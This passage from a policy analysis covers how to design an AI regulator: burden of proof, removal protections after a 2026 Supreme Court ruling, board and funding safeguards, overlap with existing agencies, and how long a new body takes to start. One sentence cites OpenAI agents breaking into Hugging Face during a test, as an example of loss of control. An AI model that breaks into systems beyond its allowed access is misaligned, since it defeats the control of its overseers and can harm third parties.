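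If the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough, uncertainty counts against release. In the last section's example, the testers' range extended above and below a limit of 1 in 1,000, so whichever side had the burden of proof would probably lose. The developer is in the best position to narrow the range because it has the most money, computing power and knowledge of the model.

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe would, if taken too far, amount to a ban, because no developer can prove that a powerful model will never cause a catastrophe. The NRC avoids this problem by requiring "reasonable assurance" instead of certainty. An AI regulator could also require more evidence at each stage of release. A developer might need modest evidence to let a few hundred vetted users try a model, more to sell access to the public, and the most to publish the weights. The early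 stages would produce some of the evidence for the later ones. When deciding whether to approve a later stage, the regulator would have to ignore the money that the developer had already spent, as the Supreme Court assumed the AEC would do with the Detroit reactor.

#### Tightening the standard over time

The regulator could also start with a rough standard and improve it as the science develops. Both US proposals allow for this. ARI wants regular updates, and the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review the rules for safety plans at least once a year.

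Nuclear regulation developed in this way, but getting from the AEC's 1956 letter to the 1986 safety goal took 30 years. Frontier models change within months, so a yearly review may be too slow. ARI partly addresses this by requiring developers to report every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, on how far AI is automating their own research. The regulator could then bring forward an update if progress sped up.

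Improving the standard later also can't undo a release of weights. If the regulator let a developer publish a model's weights in 2027, and better tests in 2028 showed that the model could help someone start a pandemic, the new standard would apply to later models but not to the copies people had already downloaded.

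## Boards, tenure, reporting lines and money

A clear mandate and a strict safety standard still depend on the people who apply them. A president or minister who dislikes a regulator's decisions can replace its leaders, withhold its funding or rewrite its draft rules, and a company can hire its officials. Legislators have several ways to guard against this, but in June 2026 the US Supreme Court took away the most important one.

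### What each protection guards against

A voting board makes a regulator harder to capture, because a company or politician has to win over three members out of five. It also slows a takeover when someone leaves. A US president can usually put an acting official in charge of an agency with a single head for months without a Senate vote, but can't appoint acting members to an independent commission.

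Fixed, staggered terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once. The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, and one term ends each June. If nobody left early, a president who took office in January would wait about two and a half years to name a majority. This delay depends on for-cause protection, because without it the president can fire commissioners before their terms end.

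Rules on party balance guard against one party controlling a commission, but they may work poorly for AI, where the disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both want strict oversight. A commission with three Republicans and two Democrats could therefore consist entirely of AI enthusiasts or entirely of AI sceptics.

The reporting line keeps the regulator from answering to a minister whose success depends on the industry. A right to report directly to the legislature guards against officials editing or suppressing its findings. Fees protect the regulator from annual budget cuts, but they can make it dependent on the companies that pay them.

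Exempting the regulator from review by the president's office protects its draft rules from economic objections raised after the experts have finished them. But that review can also catch rules that are careless or conflict with another agency's.

Limits on moving to and from industry are meant to stop officials from going easy on a future employer. They also make it harder for an AI regulator to hire, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

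### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Seila Law*

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt claimed none of them. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents can dismiss executive officials freely. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it decided that this power did not extend to FTC commissioners, because the agency's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress relied on that decision when it set up dozens of independent agencies, including the NRC.

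Humphrey himself was a poor example of expert independence. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch, Humphrey got the job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, after losing a Senate race, and had close ties to lumber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. For-cause protection therefore first helped an industry-friendly official, and it could also protect industry-friendly leaders at a safety regulator.

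In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend this protection to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because a single director ran it. After that, anyone who wanted an independent AI regulator had a strong legal reason to propose a commission.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying they were out of line with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct, and Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

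The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June. It held that for-cause protection for FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Sunstein evidently had this ruling in mind, though he didn't name it, when he wrote that the Court had thrown independent agencies "into the constitutional garbage heap".

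Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. Nobody can carry out every law alone, so other officials use the president's power on the president's behalf.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them.
4. FTC commissioners use executive power when they write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in federal court.

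Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 deleted a clause that would have let the president remove the secretary of foreign affairs, because the clause's supporters thought the Constitution already gave the president that power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the House had not decided whether Congress could limit that power.

Most of the US public bodies proposed for AI would do at least one of the things in Roberts's fourth step. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for legislators, concludes that Congress probably can't protect members of any commission that uses executive power from being removed without cause.

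If Congress protected the regulator's members from removal anyway, courts would probably strike out the protection and leave the rest of the law in place, as they have in earlier cases. The country would then have a powerful AI regulator under the president's control, which some of the law's supporters might never have voted for. Congress could add a clause cancelling the regulator's powers if its members lost their protection, but that would give any developer that wanted to be rid of the regulator a strong reason to challenge the protection in court.

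### The exceptions, and whether AI could fit one

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept independent. A president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them for cause.

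Congress can't get around *Slaughter* by putting AI regulation in the Federal Reserve. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points to a passage in *Cook* that bars Congress from giving the central bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

An AI regulator might win its own exception if it had a precedent from the founding period, but it is hard to think of one. From 1838, federal district judges, not the president, appointed steamboat boiler inspectors. That is a fair precedent for regulating a dangerous technology, but it dates from half a century after the founding, too late to support an exception.

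The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialist bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. Congress could also give part of the decision to ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure, as ARI proposes for emergency halts. Involving judges protects companies from a hostile president better than it protects the public from a lax one, because a judge can extend an order only after someone has issued it.

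The most promising exception for AI covers bodies that help Congress. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to enforce. Congress could therefore create an AI testing office modeled on the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. The office could test models and publish the results but not stop a release. If a developer refused access, a congressional committee could issue a subpoena, or the Justice Department could enforce a duty to cooperate. The office would still need political support in Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its money.

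Lawyers disagree about how much room these exceptions leave. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) describes the space for other independent agencies as "a dark and small room". The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that Roberts defined executive power so broadly that he undercut his own reassurances.

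It is also unclear how far down an agency the ruling reaches. Congress has sometimes given removal protections to "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, and the Congressional Research Service treats the status of those protections as an open question. The AI Judges in the Center for AI Policy's bill would probably be inferior officers. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

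Presidents can also make an agency's staff easier to dismiss without relying on the ruling. Civil service protections do not cover staff in policy-making positions, and Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more jobs into that category. If a future administration reclassified an AI regulator's senior testers this way, it could dismiss them much more easily. This would especially affect an FDA-style agency, where career scientists make the first decision.

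### The White House order and the NRC, 2025

Trump began treating independent agencies as his subordinates well before the Court agreed. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), the order he signed on 18 February 2025, exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers the NRC, and would cover an AI commission set up the same way.

The order requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which Sunstein once ran. Presidents had required this of ordinary departments since 1981 but had generally exempted independent agencies. The review applies to general rules, so it would probably cover an AI commission's testing standards but not its decision about one company's model.

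Other parts of the order could affect an AI commission at least as much:

- The White House budget director can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity, as far as the law allows. A commission could have enough for salaries but nothing for bioweapons tests.
- The president's and attorney general's readings of the law bind all staff. If the attorney general decided that "catastrophic risk" did not include loss of control, the commission's lawyers could not argue otherwise in court without permission.
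- Each agency's chair must regularly consult the White House economic and domestic policy councils, and the agency must have a White House liaison.

The duty to consult the National Economic Council would give a standalone regulator a role in promoting the industry again, because the council exists to advance the president's economic policy. Even if Congress gave the regulator a safety-only mandate, its chair would still have to coordinate priorities with economic advisers.

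On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

Another commissioner's term expired at the end of that month, leaving three of the five members, the minimum the NRC needs to vote on anything. Hanson's dismissal came three weeks after Trump's order to speed up reactor licensing, so the remaining members had good reason to think they could be fired if they resisted.

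Nobody has shown that the dismissal changed a particular safety decision. Such an effect would be hard to prove, because a commissioner who changed a vote to keep the job would be unlikely to admit it.

### What a US AI commission could still have

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions, even if it can't protect the members from removal. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which require a minimum number of members for a decision, and supermajority votes. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require the majority to win at least one minority vote.

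A quorum rule strengthens a safety regulator only if the law also requires a licence to release a model. Suppose an AI commission needs four of its five members to make a decision. The president wants a model approved and dismisses the two members who object. The remaining three can't license it, so if the law bans release without a licence, the model stays off the market until the Senate confirms at least one new member. But if companies may release models unless the commission objects, the dismissals prevent it from objecting and the release goes ahead.

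The drawback of a board is that it can become unable to act. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six votes for most important decisions and has often deadlocked. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member, leaving it without a quorum. An AI commission in that position would block safe models along with dangerous ones.

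Terms and party-balance rules would still have some use, but they would not restrain a president willing to dismiss members. Sotomayor points out that a president can get around party balance by firing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC, and could reduce a commission to its chair. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was left with a single commissioner in 2025, after Trump dismissed its three Democrats in May and another member left in August.

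Expert qualifications would do more to keep out cronies than to keep out people who share the president's views. Congress could require, for example, that two members have experience testing AI systems, but a president who wanted fast releases could still find qualified people who agreed. Waivers can also weaken rules on industry ties. In 2025 the White House used them to let David Sacks, then its AI adviser, work on AI policy while he still held some AI investments.

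A duty to send reports directly to Congress would be more valuable. The president could dismiss the officials who wrote a report, but that would draw attention to it. The duty would have to cover the testers' original findings and set a delivery date. Otherwise, a new chair could send a shorter version late. Officials could still classify parts of the report, so the law should name the committees that receive the classified version.

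Fees do not always protect a regulator's budget. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still sets its budget each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But secure funding does little to protect an agency from a head who wants to shrink it. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

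#### A public promise from the president

Sunstein proposes a substitute for legal protection in which the president publicly promises to remove members only for cause. He thinks this promise "could be important" even though nobody could enforce it.

Some evidence suggests that informal protection can work. Gorsuch notes that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission never said its members were protected from dismissal, yet in practice they were generally independent. Presidents and courts assumed the protection existed. This arrangement lasted for decades, but perhaps partly because people believed a court would enforce it, and they can't believe that now.

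Watergate is a closer comparison. In 1973 the attorney general promised the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, that he would keep his job unless he committed "extraordinary improprieties", and put this in a regulation. President Nixon had Cox dismissed that October anyway. Breaking the promise turned the public against Nixon so strongly that within two weeks he accepted a new prosecutor, with a stronger promise that required consulting congressional leaders before any dismissal.

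An AI commissioner would be much less famous than Cox, so voters might not notice a dismissal. The president could strengthen the promise by agreeing to publish reasons 30 days before removing anyone, which would give the commissioner and the Senate time to respond. The promise would not bind the next president.

#### Which protections could a president defeat?

| Protection | Legal after *Slaughter*? | How a determined president could defeat it |
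|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | Almost certainly not | Dismiss the member |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes, as a maximum | Dismiss the member early |
| Party balance | Undecided | Dismiss the minority and leave the seats empty |
| Expert qualifications | Probably, if many people meet them | Choose an expert who agrees |
| Quorum or four-vote rule, with licensing | Probably | Only with new members whom the Senate confirms |
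| Quorum or four-vote rule, without licensing | Probably | Dismiss enough members to stop all decisions |
| Reports straight to Congress | Probably | Replace the authors, delay or classify the report |
| Fee funding | Yes | Restrict the spending, or appoint a head who doesn't want the money |
| Public promise | Yes, but unenforceable | Break it |

Rules about how a regulator makes decisions are more durable than rules about its officials. A legal duty to publish an answer to every serious warning by a deadline binds whoever holds the job, and a court can enforce it. A president can still replace a commissioner with someone who will write bad answers, but those answers will be public.

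### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, because its courts can't strike down an act of Parliament for limiting ministers' powers. Statutes commonly let ministers remove a regulator's board members only for reasons such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness. Parliament could protect the head of an AI regulator in the same way, or require a vote of both Houses before a dismissal.

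Ministers can still force people out informally. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, resigned under pressure from ministers who wanted regulators to do more for growth. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair. A safety-only mandate would have made that pressure harder to justify, but a chair who wants other public appointments may leave quietly despite any statutory protection.

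EU law sometimes goes further and requires independence. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's six-year term early when it reorganised the office. Only that court can dismiss the EU's own data protection supervisor. Legislators could give the head of an EU AI agency similar protection. The *Meroni* ruling limits an agency's discretion but does not restrict its leaders' job security. The head of the current AI Office has no such protection, because the Commission can move its senior officials to other posts.

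### The democratic objection

Roberts's argument about accountability applies with some force to AI. How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a political choice, and five experts with secure jobs would make it for 340 million people who couldn't vote them out. He adds that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress. A developer could then lobby the committee that controls the regulator's budget.

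Supporters of independence reply that voters' representatives chose it. Congress passed the laws that set up these agencies, and Sotomayor counts more than a dozen presidents who accepted the arrangement. An essay in Washington Monthly argues that in *Slaughter* the Court took for itself Congress's power over the design of agencies. If voters come to dislike an independent regulator, Congress can change the law.

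Supporters of tenure protection can also argue that a president has a reason to accept more risk than voters would if they knew the full consequences. The benefits of releasing a model arrive within months, often before an election, while a disaster may come years later under another president. The power to dismiss commissioners also doesn't always make it clear who is responsible for a decision, because a president can warn a commissioner privately and leave no record.

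The reply is more convincing for individual cases than for the overall limit on risk. Elected politicians could set that limit themselves, as the British business committee wants, and a president who wanted to accept more danger would then have to ask openly for a higher one.

In the United States, Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but raised a different democratic worry. Congress gave agencies great power on the assumption that presidents would not fully control it, and now they will. He imagines a business out of favour with the White House facing one agency after another. A president with control over AI licences could reward friendly developers and hold back critical ones. Congress would struggle to take this power back, because the president could veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

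Gorsuch wants the courts to strike down vague grants of power. A statute that required an AI regulator only to prevent "unacceptable risk" could be an early target. Congress therefore has two reasons to write the safety standard precisely. The courts might strike down a vague one, and if they didn't, the president would decide what it meant.

### How the proposals compare

"Open" means the sponsors have not settled the point. The White House would review the rules of every US public body in the table, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss the head of each one, directly or by ordering the relevant secretary to do it. Among the US public bodies, only the AI Regulatory Commission would have several voting members, and its members' terms and party balance are open.

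| Proposal | Who leads | Reporting line | Money | Limits on industry ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | One administrator, confirmed by the Senate | President | Fees and fines | No AI shares; three-year limits before and after the job |
| Romney bill (S. 5616) | An under secretary, confirmed by the Senate | Commerce Secretary | $50 million authorised | General federal ethics law |
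| AI Regulatory Commission | Five members and a chair | Open | Perhaps company fees | General federal ethics law |
| Sanders–Casar department | A cabinet secretary | President | Congress | General federal ethics law |
| FDA-style agency | One commissioner, confirmed by the Senate | A department's secretary, if Congress copied the FDA | Congress and company fees, as at the FDA | Open |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An under secretary, with no Senate vote | Commerce Secretary | None authorised, apart from fees for a register | General federal ethics law; auditors must be independent |
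| Hassabis's standards body | A board, ideally with an independent majority | A federal supervisor | Mostly industry | Open |
| Holmes's AI Authority | Open | UK ministers | Open | Open |
| European Parliament's 2023 AI Office | A board of national representatives and an executive director | European Parliament and Council | Its own budget | EU staff rules for employees |
| Digital Enforcement Agency | Its own board | Limited Commission oversight | Open | EU staff rules for employees |

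## The objection that a new regulator would duplicate existing ones

Many critics of a standalone regulator think the United States already has enough regulators for AI. They argue that the danger of an AI system depends largely on how people use it, and that existing agencies know the fields where it is used. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected, whether a person or a program made the decision. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies over false claims about their AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and states such as California have their own laws for frontier developers.

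A new agency would have to hire its own experts on medicine, banking and aviation, or make decisions without them. Companies would answer to one more regulator for the same product, and the new regulator might reach a different decision from the existing ones. The existing agencies might also pay less attention to AI once there was an agency dedicated to it.

### Who makes the objection

A bipartisan House task force took this position in December 2024. It wanted agencies such as the FDA to regulate AI in their own industries and to decide when they needed new laws, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025). Its chair, Representative Obernolte, said AI was "already largely regulated" and that it would be foolish to try to deal with it in one big bill, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for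 Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the approach in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024). *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also favours using existing powers, "at least in the near term".

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, said Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It would also stop states from regulating AI development. For frontier models, it asked Congress to make sure national security agencies understood the risks and had plans to reduce them, but it proposed no binding rules for developers.

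Less than three months later, Obernolte published a draft law with binding rules for frontier developers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that the draft "differs wildly" from the task force's report. Obernolte evidently came to think that existing regulators did not cover everything, though he still wanted an existing department to fill the gap. His July bill would itself create minor duplication, because it would set up a new AI office in the Commerce Department while CAISI continued testing models there.

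### Four kinds of overlap

"Duplication" covers several different problems:

- **Duplicate tests:** two bodies test the same model for the same ability.
- **Conflicting orders:** one body forbids what another allows or requires. An AI regulator might make a developer block all detailed questions about viruses, for example, after the FDA had approved a hospital product that answers them.
- **Split expertise:** the few people who can test frontier models work in several small teams, and no team has enough of them.
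- **Gaps:** each body assumes that another is dealing with a risk.

Duplicate tests are probably the least harmful of these problems. They cost money and can delay a release, but a second team sometimes finds a weakness that the first one missed. Conflicting orders are worse for a company because they may leave it no lawful way to sell its product. Expertise split between agencies and gaps in oversight mainly hurt the public, and they attract less lobbying because they don't directly add to any company's costs.

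A new regulator could easily add to the first three problems. Its supporters say it would close gaps, but whether it would depends on what existing agencies can do.

### One model with three uses

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that gives medical advice and finds security flaws in software. It could also help a skilled biologist design a more dangerous virus.

| Use | Who has power over it | What they can do about the use | What they can do before release |
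|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | FDA and FTC | The FDA can require approval for software meant to diagnose or treat disease; the FTC can sue over false claims | Very little, unless the company markets the model for medical use |
| Finding software flaws | Justice Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Prosecute people who break into computers; order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems | Nothing binding; the National Security Agency (NSA) can assess the model if the company volunteers it |
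| Designing a pathogen | Justice Department and the Federal Select Agent Program | Prosecute people who make biological weapons; control which laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens | Nothing binding; CAISI can test the model if the company agrees |

The FDA's power depends on what the maker intends its product to do. A company that sells a general assistant can usually say that it isn't selling a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The pathogen programme controls physical samples, so a model that only supplies instructions is outside its remit.

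The Commerce Department has the strongest power over the model as a whole because it can require an export licence. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, export rules generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restrictions. If the company posted the weights online for anyone to download, Commerce would probably have no power to stop it, even though that kind of release is the hardest to undo.

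The Institute for Law & AI also looked at several less obvious laws. The most promising was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that the Biden administration used in an executive order to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The institute concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for licensing frontier models.

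#### The reply to the objection

No sector regulator is responsible for how a company develops a general-purpose model. CNAS, a Washington think tank, made an early version of this argument in 2023, when it called for special safeguards for frontier models "on top of existing sector-specific regulation". In *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights applies the argument to the March framework. The center thinks sector regulators could handle familiar uses of AI reasonably well, but would leave a regulatory gap around bioweapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that people can't control.

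Regulating AI by sector works especially badly for loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, with no customer and no product on sale, so no sector's regulator could have checked them first.

A central regulator could also reduce duplicate tests. Hospitals, banks and airlines build products on the same few models. If five developers each released four models a year, and six sector regulators each tested every model for ways around its safeguards, they would run 120 evaluations, while one shared body would run 20. The FDA would still have to check the medical product itself, but it could start from the shared results. It may need them, because the National Taxpayers Union's *Building a Coherent US Approach to AI Governance* warns that most existing approval processes assume that a product won't keep changing.

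This reply shows that some agency needs new powers over frontier models, but not that the agency has to be new. Congress could give those powers to the Commerce Department, as Obernolte wants. The reason to choose a new body is still the conflict between ensuring safety and promoting the industry.

### The June 2026 export order

The restrictions on Anthropic's models show that overlap can cause harm even without a new regulator. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), said that nothing in the section on this system authorised compulsory licensing.

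Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied on export law rather than the new order, so the two decisions did not strictly contradict each other. But Anthropic had just heard that review would be voluntary, and the new system did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not have used it to satisfy officials in advance.

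Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A review might have raised the legal question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, which an essay published by the Harvard Law Review describes as unsettled.

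Anthropic withdrew the models for all users. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those 18 days were the clearest harm from the episode, but they may not all be due to poor coordination, because the agencies might have agreed to hold the models back if Commerce had asked them. The episode also damaged trust. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the order as confirmation that the voluntary programme was really compulsory.

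Responsibilities were still unclear months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order left open which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, was still asking which models the system covered. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA and CAISI are running the same tests or each leaving some risks to the other.

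These agencies came into conflict even though they all answered to the same president, so keeping AI in existing departments doesn't prevent conflicts. But a new regulator wouldn't have prevented this one either, unless its statute had also limited how Commerce could use export law.

### Remedies

Congress could reduce overlap in at least five ways:

| Remedy | What it helps with most | Main drawback |
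|---|---|---|
| Narrow remit | Conflicts with sector regulators | Disputes about where the remit ends |
| Exclusive jurisdiction | Conflicting orders | Can create gaps |
| Duty to consult | Conflicting orders and gaps | Delay |
| Shared testing staff | Duplicate tests and split expertise | Every regulator may miss the same flaw |
| Transfer of CAISI | Duplicate tests and split expertise | Disruption during the move |

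#### A narrow remit

A safety-only regulator that covers a short list of extreme harms would overlap with other agencies much less than a general AI regulator. The duplication objection is far stronger against the British human rights committee's much broader proposal. Obernolte's June draft shows how a law can limit its scope. It focused on frontier developers and did not directly cover most companies that use their models, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

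Some companies would still deal with two regulators, but the regulators would not be duplicating each other's work. If OpenAI sold a medical chatbot, the FDA would check whether its advice was sound, while the AI regulator would check whether anyone could get the underlying model to help with a weapon.

#### Exclusive jurisdiction

Congress could make the new regulator the only body allowed to stop a model because of catastrophic risk. Companies would then have one set of orders to follow, but if the regulator neglected a risk, no other regulator could act on it.

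US workplace law addresses duplication by barring the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from regulating working conditions that another federal agency already regulates. In 1997 an explosion on a drilling barge in Louisiana killed four workers. When OSHA cited the barge's operator, the company argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate safety on vessels. In 2002 the Supreme Court sided with OSHA. It held that another agency's authority displaces OSHA's only if that agency has used it, and the Coast Guard had not regulated the conditions in question.

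An AI statute could copy that rule by letting other agencies keep their powers over a risk until the new regulator had issued a rule on it. The same approach would help with state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal transparency duties, its limits on the states would survive. Neither level of government would then require the disclosures.

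#### A duty to consult

Congress could require Commerce to get the AI regulator's written opinion before using export law against a model already on sale in the United States. Such consultation takes little effort, and it might have exposed the conflict in June before Anthropic's customers lost access. A deadline of a few days would stop either side from using consultation to block the other.

Sunstein's list of officials for his commission to consult omits CAISI and sector regulators such as the FDA. These agencies are the most likely to have tested the same model or approved a product built on it, so it would be better to consult them first.

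#### Shared testing staff

Several regulators could use the same testers and still make their own decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of frontier models' cyber abilities, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The paper objects that the NSA now both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

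If every regulator relied on the same testers, a method that failed to detect a model's knowledge of pathogens would mislead all the regulators at once. The AI regulator should therefore set aside some money for a second opinion on the most dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to share testing tools so that their results are comparable, which would make it easier to see when two teams disagreed.

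#### Moving CAISI

The most direct way to avoid duplicating CAISI is to move it into the new regulator, as Congress moved the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff into a new agency in 1974. This would also separate CAISI's testers from the department that promotes AI, which shared testing alone would not do. The transfer would take time, some staff might leave, and the testers would lose their daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists.

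The sector regulators could stay where they are. Commerce would still need some technical staff to apply export controls, but it could use CAISI's results instead of running its own tests. Congress would have to require this by law. Otherwise, a Commerce Secretary who disliked the new regulator's findings could hire another team to test the same models again.

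## How long a new regulator takes to start work

Critics of a standalone regulator also object that it would start work too late. A new body has to appoint a head, hire staff, get computers and write rules, and AI companies will keep releasing better models in the meantime.

How late it would be depends on what counts as starting. Six dates matter:

- the president signs the law
- the doors open, meaning that the regulator can legally use at least some of its powers
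- the Senate confirms a head
- the regulator has roughly the staff it planned for
- its first major rule takes effect
- it imposes its first penalty

These dates can come in almost any order, as three US bodies show:

| | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Transportation Security Administration | Department of Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law signed | July 2010 | November 2001 | November 2002 |
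| Doors open | July 2011 | February 2002 | January 2003 |
| Head in office | January 2012; confirmed July 2013 | January 2002 | January 2003 |
| Staff | Planned more than 1,200 by the end of 2012 | About 56,000 screeners by the end of 2002 | Most moved from older bodies in March 2003 |
| Rules | Main mortgage rule in force January 2014 | Took over aviation security rules in February 2002 | Inherited rules from the start |
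| Penalties | First one in July 2012 | Took over existing enforcement | Took over existing enforcement |

### The consumer bureau, 2010 to 2014

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the best comparison for an AI regulator, because Congress created it to take consumer protection away from agencies that had other priorities. President Obama signed the law on 21 July 2010. Less than two months later, the Treasury secretary chose the law's first anniversary as the date for seven agencies to hand over their consumer work, according to the CFPB's *Bureau milestones*.

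The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had unusually good conditions for a quick start. The Treasury commissioned a study of earlier new agencies in May 2010, before the law creating the bureau passed. By June 2011 the bureau had requested more than $135 million from the Federal Reserve, its guaranteed source of funding. It also used the Treasury's financial systems instead of building its own. But *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General, found that a month before opening, the bureau had filled only four of its six most senior posts below director and 19 of the 35 at the next level. It had offered jobs to 349 people at the older agencies, and 172 had accepted by the end of June.

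The biggest problem was that the bureau opened without a director. Until the Senate confirmed one, the Treasury secretary could use the powers the bureau inherited from older agencies but not most of the new ones. The bureau could examine large banks, for example, but could not begin supervising payday lenders. Obama nominated Richard Cordray in July 2011, but Senate Republicans blocked him because they wanted Congress to replace the single director with a commission and take control of the bureau's budget.

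On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without a Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's January 4, 2012, Recess Appointments* explains that he claimed the power to do so during a Senate recess, although the Senate was holding brief sessions every few days. The appointment let the bureau use all its powers. On 18 July it announced its first penalty, fining Capital One $25 million for misleading credit card customers and ordering about $140 million in refunds, according to CNNMoney's *Capital One to pay $210 million in fines, consumer refunds* (2012). The bureau didn't need to write a new rule first, because the statute itself banned deceptive practices.

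The Senate confirmed Cordray on 16 July 2013, by 66 votes to 34 (CU Times, *Cordray Wins Appointment After Senate Deal*, 2013). A year later the Supreme Court ruled that three other appointments, which Obama had made on the day he first appointed Cordray, were invalid. The chairman of the House committee that oversaw the bureau said the ruling called 18 months of Cordray's decisions into question. But Cordray had already reapproved them after his confirmation, and one lawyer told Dodd Frank Update that any remaining legal problems would probably stay theoretical.

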